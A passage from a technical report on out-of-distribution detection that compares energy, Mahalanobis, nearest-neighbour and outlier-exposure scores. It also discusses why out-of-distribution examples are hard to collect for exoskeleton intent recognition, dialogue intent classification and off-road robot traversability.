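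For the top row, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The highest probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.98, and the logarithm of 152.1 is 5.02. By both scores, the input in the middle row is more suspicious than the one in the top row. The scores differ on the bottom row, where each raw output is 2 lower than in the top row. The softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs, so the highest probability is still 0.98, while the energy rises by 2.

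Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real pictures. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave one of its own test pictures a softmax probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They explain the difference with the identity

log max_y p(y|x) = E(x) + max_y f_y(x).

Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high top output, so adding the two cancels much of the useful signal.

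On six OOD datasets, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on close-ups of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The energy score therefore helped most at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs and improved the overall ranking much less.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy has a sounder theoretical basis because it tracks the density of the inputs. *FEVER-OOD* explains that if e^{f_y(x)} is proportional to the joint probability of input x and label y, then summing over the labels gives a quantity proportional to p(x), and the energy is −log p(x) plus a constant.

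That is a big assumption. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it stays the same if the network subtracts 2 from every output for one picture and 20 for another. These shifts don't change any prediction, but they make the energies almost arbitrary. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of ID inputs, because it keeps pushing up the output of the correct label, which dominates the sum. So it is reasonable to expect low energy on ID data, but the loss doesn't require high energy on other inputs.

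### Scores from the classifier's features

Neither output score can flag the moose, whose raw outputs were the same as a car's. Other detectors use the network's *features*, the numbers it computes in the layers before the output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class:

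1. Run every training picture through the network and record its features, f(x).
2. Average the features of each class c to get a centre, μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix, Σ, for all the classes together. It records how much each feature varies around the centres and which features vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to every centre and keep the smallest:

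M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each difference relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose length and furriness vary independently around each class centre, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The centres are (−2, 0) for cars and (2, 0) for lorries. A car one unit longer than average scores 1²/1² = 1. The moose, at (−2, 5), scores 5²/0.5² = 100. The tram, at (6, 0), which looked less suspicious than a real lorry under the softmax score, scores 4²/1² = 16. If each class forms a Gaussian cloud, about 95% of cars and lorries score below 6, so a threshold of 6 catches the moose and the tram.

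Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian clouds with a known result that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the correct label probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. But a softmax can also fit classes that aren't Gaussian, so they claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As indirect evidence, they show that choosing the label with the nearest centre is about as accurate as using the softmax.

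In their experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the basic distance detected 55% of the house numbers at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 32% for the softmax score. The full method, which also slightly alters each input and combines distances from several layers of the network, detected 96%. According to Hsu and colleagues, the full method fitted the weight given to each layer on examples that included OOD data, so the 55% better indicates how well the distance works with ID data alone.

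*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assuming any particular shape for the classes. It stores the features of the training pictures, each scaled to length 1: z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖. For a new input with scaled features z\*, it sorts the stored pictures by their distance from z\* and takes the distance to the k-th nearest as the score:

r_k(z\*) = ‖z\* − z_(k)‖.

If k is 1, a single odd training picture can make a similarly odd test picture look familiar. A larger k requires several similar training pictures, so a rare kind of lorry with only a few examples in the training set can look unfamiliar. The method must store the training features and search them for every input, though modern search software takes only milliseconds even with billions of images.

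### Density models and reconstruction error

Some detectors need neither a classifier nor class labels. A *density model* learns to assign high probability to ID inputs. Its score is −log p(x), so less probable inputs score higher and are more suspicious. This approach follows the reasoning of *FEVER-OOD* most directly. However, several groups have found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, which is why Liu and colleagues used a classifier's energy instead.

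*Reconstruction error* is the score of the autoencoders that engineers used to monitor gearboxes. If an encoder g compresses the input and a decoder h rebuilds it, the score is

r(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖².

Suppose an input consists of three pixel values, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). If the network returns (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it returns (0.3, 0.6, 0.4), the error is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. The method assumes that the compressed code can hold little beyond what is typical of ID inputs.

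Hendrycks and Gimpel combined reconstruction with classification in an *abnormality module*. They attached a decoder to a classifier and trained the two together on ID data, then froze those layers and trained a small additional network to tell clean training examples from noisy copies. In a speech-recognition test, the noisy copies contained artificial white, brown and pink noise, while the test recordings contained realistic noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. The module raised the average AUROC from the softmax score's 0.80 to 0.97. It also raised it from 0.79 to 0.90 on Chinese speech, which is more impressive because that test did not involve adding noise.

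The realistic noise hardly affected the speech recogniser, whose error rate was 29.7% on the normal test set and 30.4% on the distorted recordings. Flagging those recordings counts as a success in the any-shift setting, but in the model-specific setting, where the detector should flag only the recogniser's mistakes, most of the extra flags would be false alarms.

### Outliers made from in-distribution data

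The abnormality module learned from examples that stood in for OOD data, though Hendrycks and Gimpel made all of them from ID data. Later methods develop this idea further. The developer creates artificial outliers and trains the classifier with two goals:

total loss = classification loss on ID data + λ × penalty for accepting artificial outliers,

where λ sets the importance of the second goal. The methods differ mostly in how they make the outliers:

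- **Corrupting an input.** Hendrycks and Gimpel blurred, rotated or added noise to handwritten digits. *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* (2021) also uses image corruptions, and studies which combinations of them work best.
- **Mixing classes.** *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (2022) blends an ID picture with pictures from several other classes. A blend of a car, a lorry and a bus belongs to none of the three, so the network learns not to assign it to any class.
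- **Sampling unlikely features.** *VOS* (2022) creates *virtual outliers* as feature vectors, with no pictures behind them. It fits a distribution to the features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis method does, and draws samples from the regions where that distribution has low probability.

In the two-feature example, a virtual outlier might lie at (−2, 1.5), which is three standard deviations furrier than the average car. Because it differs from the average car only in furriness, the classifier has to use that feature to tell them apart, which the labels alone did not require. The developer does not need to know about moose to create this outlier, but *VOS* can only sample in directions that the network's features still represent.

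Du, who led the work on *VOS*, also discusses it in a 2025 thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*. Object detectors find and label the objects in a picture, and the thesis reports that *VOS* lowered their FPR95 by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method. The practical argument for virtual outliers is that developers don't have to collect real ones and then remove any that overlap with the ID data.

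Training on artificial outliers literally satisfies the ID-only assumption, since no real OOD examples are used before the test, but it adds the developer's guess about what OOD data looks like. If the test data matches that guess, the result will be too optimistic. In a test on handwritten digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel used Gaussian noise to make some of the training outliers, and one of their five OOD test sets was pure Gaussian noise. The module's AUROC of 1.00 on that set is therefore weak evidence that it can detect other kinds of OOD data. It also scored 1.00 on printed letters, compared with 0.87 for the softmax score, and the overlap in noise can't explain that result. Making outliers by mixing training examples carries a different risk, because the mixture may be a valid ID example, as when the midpoint between a short lorry and a long car is an ordinary van.

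### Where the assumption came from

The assumption is older than deep learning, as the gearbox monitors show, but it entered work on deep networks gradually. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" in 2016. Their baseline already satisfied the strict assumption, since they trained an ordinary classifier and used other datasets only to test it. But they presented the baseline as a simple starting point and did not require later work to train on in-distribution data only.

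The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), gives an explicit argument against training on OOD images. There can be infinitely many of them, so retraining would be expensive, and a network that had to both classify ID images and reject all others might need to be extremely large. ODIN leaves the classifier alone. It divides the raw outputs by a large number T before applying the softmax, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the highest softmax probability S:

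x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ S(x)).

The shift helps because it tends to raise S more for ID images than for OOD images. However, the developer has to choose T and ε, and the original experiments used OOD images to choose them. Hsu and colleagues point out that those experiments used a separately tuned ε for each OOD test set. ODIN therefore used OOD data for tuning, though not for training.

Lee and colleagues objected in 2018 that tuning on OOD examples is "often impossible", because nobody has them in advance. Hsu and colleagues then treated the absence of OOD data as a separate problem setting in *Generalized ODIN: Detecting Out-of-distribution Image without Learning from Out-of-distribution Data*. Their experiments use only ID data for both training and tuning. They mention earlier attempts to learn without OOD data, but they state the restriction explicitly for both stages and rerun ODIN and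 the Mahalanobis method under it.

The following table shows where several of these methods used real OOD data in their original form:

| Method | Real OOD data before the final test |
|---|---|
| Softmax score (2016) | None |
| ODIN (2017) | Tuning |
| Mahalanobis distance, full version (2018) | Fitting the layer weights, tuning |
| Energy score (2020) | None |
| Energy score with retraining (2020) | Training the classifier, tuning |
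| *Generalized ODIN* (2020) | None |

Hsu and colleagues also proposed a new score, based on what a classifier's probabilities leave out. An ordinary classifier takes for granted that its input is in-distribution, a condition they write as d_in. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x).

Suppose a picture of a deer is out-of-distribution. The probability that it is in-distribution and shows a car might be 0.09, and the probability that it is in-distribution at all might be 0.1. Both are correctly low, but the classifier outputs the first divided by the second, which is 0.9. A detector would do better to use either of the two probabilities than their ratio.

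A network would need examples labeled as ID and OOD to learn these two probabilities directly. Hsu and colleagues admit there is "no principled way" to learn them without such labels, so they build the division into the network by writing each raw output as a quotient, f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x), and hope that training will separate the two parts. The score uses the highest h_i(x). The training loss doesn't force h and g to behave like the two probabilities.

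The results were nonetheless good on the standard tests. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and a threshold that accepted 95% of its pictures, the new method caught 77% of house numbers. The softmax score caught 19%, and ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, without OOD tuning, caught 35% and 43%. The picture changed with DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes and compared the AUROC on two kinds of OOD data:

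| Detector | Photographs of new classes | Sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| ODIN, without OOD tuning | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance, without OOD tuning | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| *Generalized ODIN* | 0.70 | 0.85 |

*Generalized ODIN* was better than the softmax score at detecting sketches but worse at detecting new classes. This is the opposite of what we want from a detector that should accept a car in snow and flag a deer. In-distribution data alone does not specify which kind of difference matters, so the design of the score determines which kind a method detects better.

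### Backbones pretrained on web data

All of these methods assumed that the developer knows what data the network was trained on. That was true of a classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Today, many developers start from a *backbone*, a large network already trained on other data, and adapt it to their task. If the backbone was trained on billions of web images, those images probably included many of deer and moose. The title of *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) had already raised the problem that data can be outside the task and still be familiar to the network.

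The effect is clearest with vision-language models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer only has to write a list of labels. CLIP turns each label into a phrase such as "a photo of a car", converts the phrase and the picture into vectors, and uses the similarity between them as the raw output for that label. For this kind of classifier, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) defines an OOD input as one whose true label is not on the developer's list.

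For CLIP, then, whether a picture is OOD has little to do with the training data. In one test by Liang and colleagues, ImageNet-10 supplies the ID classes and ImageNet-20 the OOD classes, and in another the roles are reversed. The same picture is therefore ID in one test and OOD in the other, although CLIP has not changed. The most common score for CLIP still uses the softmax score's formula, with the raw outputs divided by a temperature. Liang and colleagues' score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the highest raw output and the others, which is 4.5 for the outputs (5, 1, 0) and 0.75 for (2, 1.5, 1). To decide how many outputs to include, they simulate outliers from at most 100 ID examples, so they use no real OOD pictures before the test.

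A developer can also ask a language model for things that might turn up on a road and add "deer" and "moose" to the list as labels to reject. This uses no OOD images, but the names still provide information about the OOD classes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small artificial example that an invented label can make the detector more likely to reject ID inputs if the label's vector falls among those of the ID classes. In the paper's alternative, the language model lists the visible parts of the known classes only, and the detector checks whether the expected parts are present and fit together. If the known class is a basket, the detector can reject a bucket because its body has the wrong texture, and a cup because its handle is in the wrong place.

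In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) consider definitions based on unseen classes ill-posed and unverifiable for most leading vision-language models. These models are closed, or their developers release the trained weights but not the data, so an outsider can't check whether a class was absent from training. In their benchmark, an object counts as OOD if the models are likely to have learned it poorly, either because it is marginal to the scene or because it appears in an unusual form, even if its class is common. They find such objects by looking for weak matches between image and label in several models, with people checking the results, and then put about 40,000 yes-or-no questions to ten vision-language models. This definition of OOD depends less on what was in the training data and more on what the model gets wrong.

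This method of selection is partly circular. If some models match an object poorly with its label, similar models are likely to answer questions about it badly. An object can also be hard to recognise even if it appeared often in training. Lin and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that their data has negligible overlap in meaning with the training data of open models, but nobody outside the companies that make closed models can run the same check on those.

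Pretraining therefore separates two claims within the ID-only assumption. A developer can still promise that they used no example marked as OOD to build the detector. The stronger claim, that the whole system learned only from ID data, is usually false for a web-trained backbone if ID means the developer's own classes. This helps someone who wants to detect deer, since a network that has seen deer is more likely to have features that separate them from cars. It causes trouble when a test uses deer to represent unknown objects, because a good result may not carry over to a vehicle designed after the backbone was trained. Krumpl and colleagues avoid this contamination by testing only networks trained on ImageNet, but their results therefore describe a kind of network that many developers no longer start from.

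## Why are out-of-distribution examples hard to get in human intent recognition?

The ID-only assumption has a more practical basis in human intent recognition than in work on photographs, where it can seem self-imposed because pictures of deer, for example, are easy to find. Human intent recognition covers two tasks. A wearable robot uses sensors on a person's body to infer how the person is about to move, and a dialogue system infers what a person wants from an *utterance*, which is something they say or type. Both kinds of system usually choose from a fixed list of answers, but people often do or ask for things that are not on the list.

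### Inferring a wearer's next movement

An *exoskeleton* is a frame that fits around the body and adds force to the wearer's movements, and a powered prosthesis replaces a missing limb. Either device must detect whether its wearer is walking, climbing stairs or sitting down, because a push timed for a walking step can trip someone who is doing something else. Most devices use inertial measurement units, which measure acceleration and rotation, and encoders, which measure joint angles. Some also use electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin.

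Many of these systems can only output one of a fixed set of classes, even when none of them fits. *OLIVE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hip exoskeleton that uses EMG and motion sensors to classify the wearer's intent as walking, climbing, slope or uneven ground. The method in *Simultaneous Locomotion Mode Classification and Continuous Gait Phase Estimation for Transtibial Prostheses* (Posh, Li and Wensing, 2024) compares the wearer's latest movements with a stored average stride for each of seven kinds of walking and climbing, then picks the closest match. It was right more than 99% of the time on steady movements from the one person who tested it. If that person sat down, it would still return one of the seven labels.

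Semantic and covariate shift both occur here:

| | Familiar wearer | New wearer |
|---|---|---|
| **Known manoeuvre** | In-distribution | Covariate shift |
| **New manoeuvre** | Semantic shift | Both shifts |

A familiar wearer can also cause a covariate shift by doing a known manoeuvre in an unusual way. Dal Prete, Orhan and colleagues (2024) found in *Locomotion Mode Transitions* that their system had trouble with people who climbed stairs as if they were running. Stair climbing was one of the system's known manoeuvres, but this style did not fit its learned thresholds.

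There are four main reasons why a developer can't simply record the missing cases.

The set of possible movements has no clear end. Posh and colleagues describe a "nearly infinite task landscape", and Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, think that a training set of all possible actions is unlikely to be achievable. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, make the same point about datasets in general, which capture only a narrow snapshot of real behaviour however large they are. Choosing which movements to record, and being confident that the wearer will never make another, is harder than recording them. Posh and colleagues estimate that their method could handle about 700 kinds of movement on a prosthesis's own computer, and it needs only about ten strides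 of each, so the full training set would be about 7,000 strides, which is a lot but possible to record.

Some of the most important movements are dangerous to record. Developers especially want to know what the sensors measure during a stumble or a fall, but causing one puts the participant at risk. A harness makes a staged fall safer, but a person who expects to fall may move differently from one who doesn't. High-impact movements can also cause hardware problems. Tourk and colleagues planned to include jumping jacks in their outdoor test, but two of the three participants skipped them for this reason.

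Sensor signals change with each new wearer because people differ in their skin, muscles and ways of moving, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ensemble diverse hypotheses and knowledge distillation for unsupervised cross-subject adaptation*. One person's signals also change with fatigue, skin conductivity and the exact position of the sensors. The researchers consider it infeasible to collect and label many signals and train a new classifier for every user. Their method needs recordings from the new wearer but no labels, and it reached average accuracies of 94.4% and 97.4% on two public datasets. The device can also cause a shift. Dal Prete and colleagues tried their method on a light exoskeleton with one powered joint direction per leg and a more complex one with three, and people sat down more slowly in the complex one.

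Finally, transitions between movements have no clear label. Someone who slows down, turns and sits on a bench is walking at the start and sitting at the end, but no exact moment separates the two. A developer who records a transition still has to decide which parts of it are OOD.

The right response also depends on the kind of shift. It may be safest for the device to switch off during a new manoeuvre, but it is usually better to adapt to a new or tired wearer. The *OLIVE* controller gives more weight to its personalised part when it detects a change in the wearer's state, so a detector that can't tell the two shifts apart could make the device adapt more when it should stop helping.

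### An ankle exoskeleton that switches itself off

Tourk and colleagues built a detector for an ankle exoskeleton that helps with walking and jogging. The exoskeleton's controller estimates the *gait phase*, which is how far the wearer is through the current stride, and sets how hard the exoskeleton pushes based on that estimate. A squatting person has no gait phase, but the controller estimates one anyway, just as a food classifier assigns a food label to a selfie.

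Each boot measures acceleration and rotation in three directions, along with the ankle's angle, which the system uses to calculate the ankle's velocity. Together, the two boots provide 16 values at each time step. The detector reads them in windows of 175 time steps, or about one second. The training data came from nine people who walked and jogged on a treadmill at various speeds and slopes, with and without the exoskeleton's help.

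The detector works as follows:

1. Seven networks learn to predict the gait phase of both legs from the training data. They predict the sine of the phase, which avoids the sudden jump from 100% to 0% when the heel strikes the ground.
2. For each new window x, the detector measures how much the seven predictions disagree. If l₁, …, l₇ are the predictions for the left leg and r₁, …, r₇ those for the right, the score is Ψ(x) = [Var(l₁, …, l₇) + Var(r₁, …, r₇)] / 2.
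3. It takes the median score over the last half second, which removes brief spikes but delays its response by about a quarter of a second.
4. If the result is above the threshold, the motors release and the exoskeleton stops helping.

The idea is that training makes the networks' predictions similar for walking and jogging, but not for other movements. For example, if they predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for one leg during an ordinary step, the variance is about 0.0001. If they predict −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 during a squat, the variance is about 0.19, more than a thousand times larger.

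Tourk and colleagues set the threshold using ID data alone, so that 99.5% of the training scores fall below it. But their study isn't strictly ID-only, because they tested their detectors during development on a validation set that included sitting, standing exercises, jumping and walking backwards. They used the results to guide the design of the networks, their settings and the rule for choosing the threshold. They report that the seven-network detector worked well without this tuning and suggest that other developers with similar data might not need a validation set.

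They compared four detectors on three new people, who made some movements that were absent from the validation set, such as lying down. The table gives the AUROC and *Youden's J*, which is the share of OOD windows flagged plus the share of ID windows accepted, minus 100%. J is 100% for a perfect detector and about 0% for one that flags windows at random.

| Detector | J | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Seven networks that predict gait phase | 92.3% | 0.993 |
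| Networks that predict a quantity calculated from the sensor data | 70.9% | 0.988 |
| Generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real ID data from artificial data | 63.0% | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder, scored by how isolated an input's compressed code is | 58.5% | 0.909 |

The two ensembles rank the movements almost equally well, but their J values differ by more than 20 points, largely because of the threshold. The reported figures imply that the second ensemble's threshold was too high, so it accepted about 99% of ID windows but missed about 28% of OOD windows. With the best threshold for the test data, its J would have been 89.5%. Choosing a threshold this way requires OOD data, which a developer with only ID data does not have.

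The autoencoder shows how misleading a small set of OOD examples can be. Its J was 84.9% on the validation set, which Tourk and colleagues used during development, but only 58.5% on the test set. They had also tried the usual score, reconstruction error, but it failed because many of the OOD movements involved sitting or standing still. These signals were simpler than the familiar ones, and an autoencoder can easily rebuild a signal that hardly changes, even if it has never seen one before.

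Tourk and colleagues then tested the seven-network detector outdoors with three more people, this time with the exoskeleton switching on and off automatically. The participants' activities included walking, jogging, climbing stairs, picking up objects, sitting on a bench, jumping off a kerb and hanging with their feet off the ground. Three outside observers watched the videos and labelled two or more steps of walking or jogging as ID and everything else as OOD, settling disagreements by majority vote.

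| Movement | Correct response | Share of time correct |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on level ground | Accept | 89.4% |
| Walking up and down slopes | Accept | 96.7% |
| Jogging | Accept | 86.5% |
| Stairs | Flag | 71.1% |
| Other slow movements | Flag | 90.7% |
| Other fast movements | Flag | 86.7% |

Overall, J fell from 92.3% to 74.4% and the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.818, though these figures are rough because there were only three participants. The threshold gave false alarms on 0.5% of the training data, but on about 11% of level walking and 13% of jogging outdoors. These were known manoeuvres by new people on new ground, so a threshold that suited the original nine people on a treadmill did not keep its false-alarm rate under covariate shift. Tourk and colleagues cite evidence that users trust an exoskeleton less if it unexpectedly withholds help on 2–5% of steps. The 11% is a share of time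 rather than steps, but it is high enough to be a concern.

The detector did worst on the stairs of the outdoor course, apparently because they were shallow. Each step was 15 cm high and 41 cm deep, a slope of about 20 degrees. On a steeper staircase, with steps 18 cm high and 28.5 cm deep (about 32 degrees), the detector was right 88.9% of the time. The shallow stairs were more like the ramps in the training data, which made them a near-OOD case. Tourk and colleagues argue that missing such cases is less dangerous than other misses, because the controller may still provide useful help on a movement so close to walking. Accepting the shallow stairs might even be right in the model-specific setting, where only inputs that the system handles badly are flagged. The study doesn't settle this, because it counts all stairs as OOD whether or not the help was useful.

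Transitions between ID and OOD movements were harder still. Within half a second of a transition, the detector was right only 65.5% of the time, compared with 89.1% elsewhere. Part of the reason is that just after a transition, each one-second window still contains some of the previous movement. Tourk and colleagues suggest changing the force gradually during transitions instead of switching it fully on or off.

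### A hip exoskeleton on the stairs

A second exoskeleton does have a classifier that can output "none of these". *Using Intent Estimation and Decision Theory to Support Lifting Motions* (Callens, Ducastel and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip exoskeleton that stores energy in springs and can lock them when the wearer needs support. It recognises three ways of lifting a box: squatting, stooping to the left and stooping to the right. Six people supplied 60 examples of squatting and 30 of each kind of stooping.

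The controller compares the recent angles of both hips with a model of each motion, using the Mahalanobis distance, and converts the result into a probability P_j for motion j. The developers had no model of all other motions, so they used a rule of thumb:

P_other = (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃).

The controller then scales the four values to add up to one. Suppose a movement fits none of the models well and has values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The value for "other" is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.68, or about 66% after scaling. If a step on the stairs resembles a left stoop, the values might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The value for "other" is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.08, or about 7% after scaling. The rule needs no OOD examples, but it can recognise a movement as new only if it looks different from all the known ones.

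The controller decides whether to lock the springs by weighting these probabilities by the benefit or harm of locking. Callens and colleagues could not calculate the harm for unseen motions, so they used the worst value for walking, which the locked springs are known to hinder. Their choice relies on knowledge of one kind of OOD movement, even though the motion models cover only lifting.

Eight people tested the controller, which had no examples of stair walking. It mistakenly locked the springs between 1 and 20 times for each person as they went up and down eleven stairs. Callens and colleagues found that its motion models could not distinguish stair walking from stooping to one side.

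An extended controller made no false locks on the stairs or on level ground. It adds a calibration step in which the wearer stands up straight, and it can lock only when both hips are bending at 1 radian per second or faster. Only three people tried this version, but the original controller had made 45 false locks on the stairs with the same three people, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

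Callens and colleagues credit the speed rule for the improvement. Their comparison supports this, since a much simpler controller that used only the speed rule also made no false locks for any of the eight participants. The rule probably succeeded where the learned models failed because people climb stairs one leg at a time, so both hips rarely bend quickly together. But the result doesn't show that the exoskeleton can reject unseen movements in general. Sitting down quickly also bends both hips, and the study tested only lifting, walking and stairs.

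### Requests that a dialogue system cannot handle

For a dialogue system, an *intent* is a kind of request it can carry out, such as paying a bill or setting an alarm. A request that fits none of its intents is *out-of-scope*, this field's term for a semantic shift. A familiar request in an unfamiliar dialect would be a covariate shift. If the system fails to detect an out-of-scope request, it may do something the user never asked for.

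Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard dataset, CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They built it because existing datasets had a label for every example. CLINC150 covers 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking and travel, and adds requests that belong to none of those intents. Larson and colleagues found that classifiers did well on the supported intents but struggled to identify the out-of-scope requests.

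The intent recognition dataset CLINC150 includes OOD examples. Its usual version has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some researchers still choose to train only on ID data. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) excludes the out-of-scope requests from training to follow the approach of OOD detection, and *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 to the test set.

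Studies that use language models differ in whether they keep these out-of-scope requests. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which uses several language-model agents to sort texts into categories, keeps the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests and counts "none" as their correct category. It reports that two earlier papers on clustering with language models discarded the out-of-scope examples. A test without such examples does not penalize a system that assigns every request to some category, but in use that system would misclassify every out-of-scope request it received.

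In *D2U*, Yilmaz and Toraman (2022) measured how much out-of-scope training data helps. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise the intents in six datasets. Their ID-only score measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from equal across all intents, since roughly equal probabilities suggest that no intent fits. In a second version, they also trained the classifier to give equal probabilities on out-of-scope text, which is a form of outlier exposure. They also tried a binary classifier trained only to separate supported requests from out-of-scope text.

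| Dataset | ID-only AUROC | AUROC with out-of-scope training, best of three versions | Binary classifier AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (insurance) | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.972 |
| Banking | 0.970 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| CLINC150 | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.856 |
| HWU64 (general requests) | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.880 |
| SNIPS (voice assistant) | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| TOP (navigation) | 0.732 | 0.975 | 0.973 |

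Training on out-of-scope examples helped on all six datasets, but the benefit varied greatly. The detector trained only on in-distribution data was already good on CLINC150, so it gained little there. On TOP, it went from poor to very good. When the threshold held either false alarms or misses at 10%, the other error rate fell from more than 50% to less than 6%.

The source of the out-of-scope text helps explain the difference. TOP contains requests that its developers labelled as unsupported, including one about how many skating rinks are available in the South Pacific the next morning. This looks much like a request for directions or local information, and the ordinary classifier assigned it to a known intent with high confidence. For the four datasets without out-of-scope examples, Yilmaz and Toraman borrowed text from a larger version of CLINC150's out-of-scope set, most of which came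 from Wikipedia. A classifier can separate general text from questions about a bank account by topic alone, which probably explains the binary classifier's score of 0.999 on Banking. The binary classifier did much worse on CLINC150, where the supported requests cover many topics.

Borrowed out-of-scope examples can also turn out to be in scope. HWU64 includes many general questions, and Yilmaz and Toraman suspect that some of these questions overlap with the text they added as out-of-scope. Training on that text raised the AUROC on HWU64 but lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of out-of-scope requests caught, from 76% to 69% or less.

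The comparison favours training with out-of-scope data in one respect, because the training and test examples came from the same collections. The comparison doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new kind of unsupported request. The ID-only results that involve a threshold also depend partly on out-of-scope data, because Yilmaz and Toraman chose the thresholds for F1 on validation data that included such requests.

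### Cost, danger or coverage?

OOD examples can be collected for both tasks. Tourk and colleagues collected enough from only three people to make up 80% of their offline test data, and Larson and colleagues collected more than a thousand out-of-scope requests. Many OOD examples are easy to collect. Someone who already has a participant in an exoskeleton can ask them to sit down, and someone who runs a dialogue system can save the requests it fails to handle.

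Danger makes it hard to collect examples of stumbles, falls and some high-impact movements. These examples matter because a wrong push from the device may do the most harm during such movements, but danger doesn't explain why training data lacks sitting, squatting or unsupported requests. The time needed to label data matters most for covariate shift, since every new wearer brings new signals. But the device can record those signals as soon as the wearer puts it on, so methods that adapt without labels are attractive.

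Covering the range of possible OOD inputs is the most general obstacle, because it remains difficult even when recording is cheap and safe. The autoencoder's test result shows how poorly a detector can do on new people and movements after a developer has tuned it on a few examples. This is a good reason not to treat the available OOD examples as a full description of what a detector will meet. They are still useful, since a handful of sitting and standing movements was enough to reveal that reconstruction error did not work.

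Training data can gradually cover more cases after a system is deployed. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues propose that robots and other autonomous systems store the OOD inputs they detect, so that developers can label them and add them to the training data. But this mostly collects examples that the detector already catches. It would miss the shallow stairs that the ankle exoskeleton classified as walking, unless the wearer or an observer reported the mistake.

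## Why are out-of-distribution examples hard to get for terrain traversability?

*Traversability* is how safely and easily a given robot can cross a piece of terrain. An exoskeleton developer can collect OOD examples by asking a participant to sit down, but developers of off-road robots don't want to drive one into a tree or over a ledge to collect data. A robot that learns traversability by driving therefore collects many examples of ground it can cross and very few of ground it can't. Developers often treat the ground the robot has covered as the ID data and use a detector to find ground that looks different.

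### How a robot labels its own data

When a robot drives over a patch of ground, it shows that it can cross that patch, so nobody has to label the patch by hand. Seo, Sim and Shim (2023), in *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only*, turn a drive into labelled images as follows:

1. A vehicle records camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software then reconstructs the vehicle's path.
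2. For each image, the method finds the points that the wheels touched during the next ten seconds and calculates where those points appear in the image.
3. It removes points that the camera couldn't see. If the vehicle later drove behind a rock, those points would otherwise fall on the rock and label it as safe.
4. It labels the pixels between the left and right wheel tracks as positive and leaves all other pixels unlabelled.

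If the vehicle crosses a meadow once, it produces only a narrow strip of positive pixels. Most of the meadow stays unlabelled, even though all of it may be safe.

Other systems also grade the ground. Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, compare the velocity that a four-legged robot was told to reach, v̄, with the velocity it achieved, v. The subscripts x and y stand for the two horizontal directions:

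v_error = ½[(v̄_x − v_x)² + (v̄_y − v_y)²]

τ = 1 / (1 + e^{k(v_error − v_thr)}).

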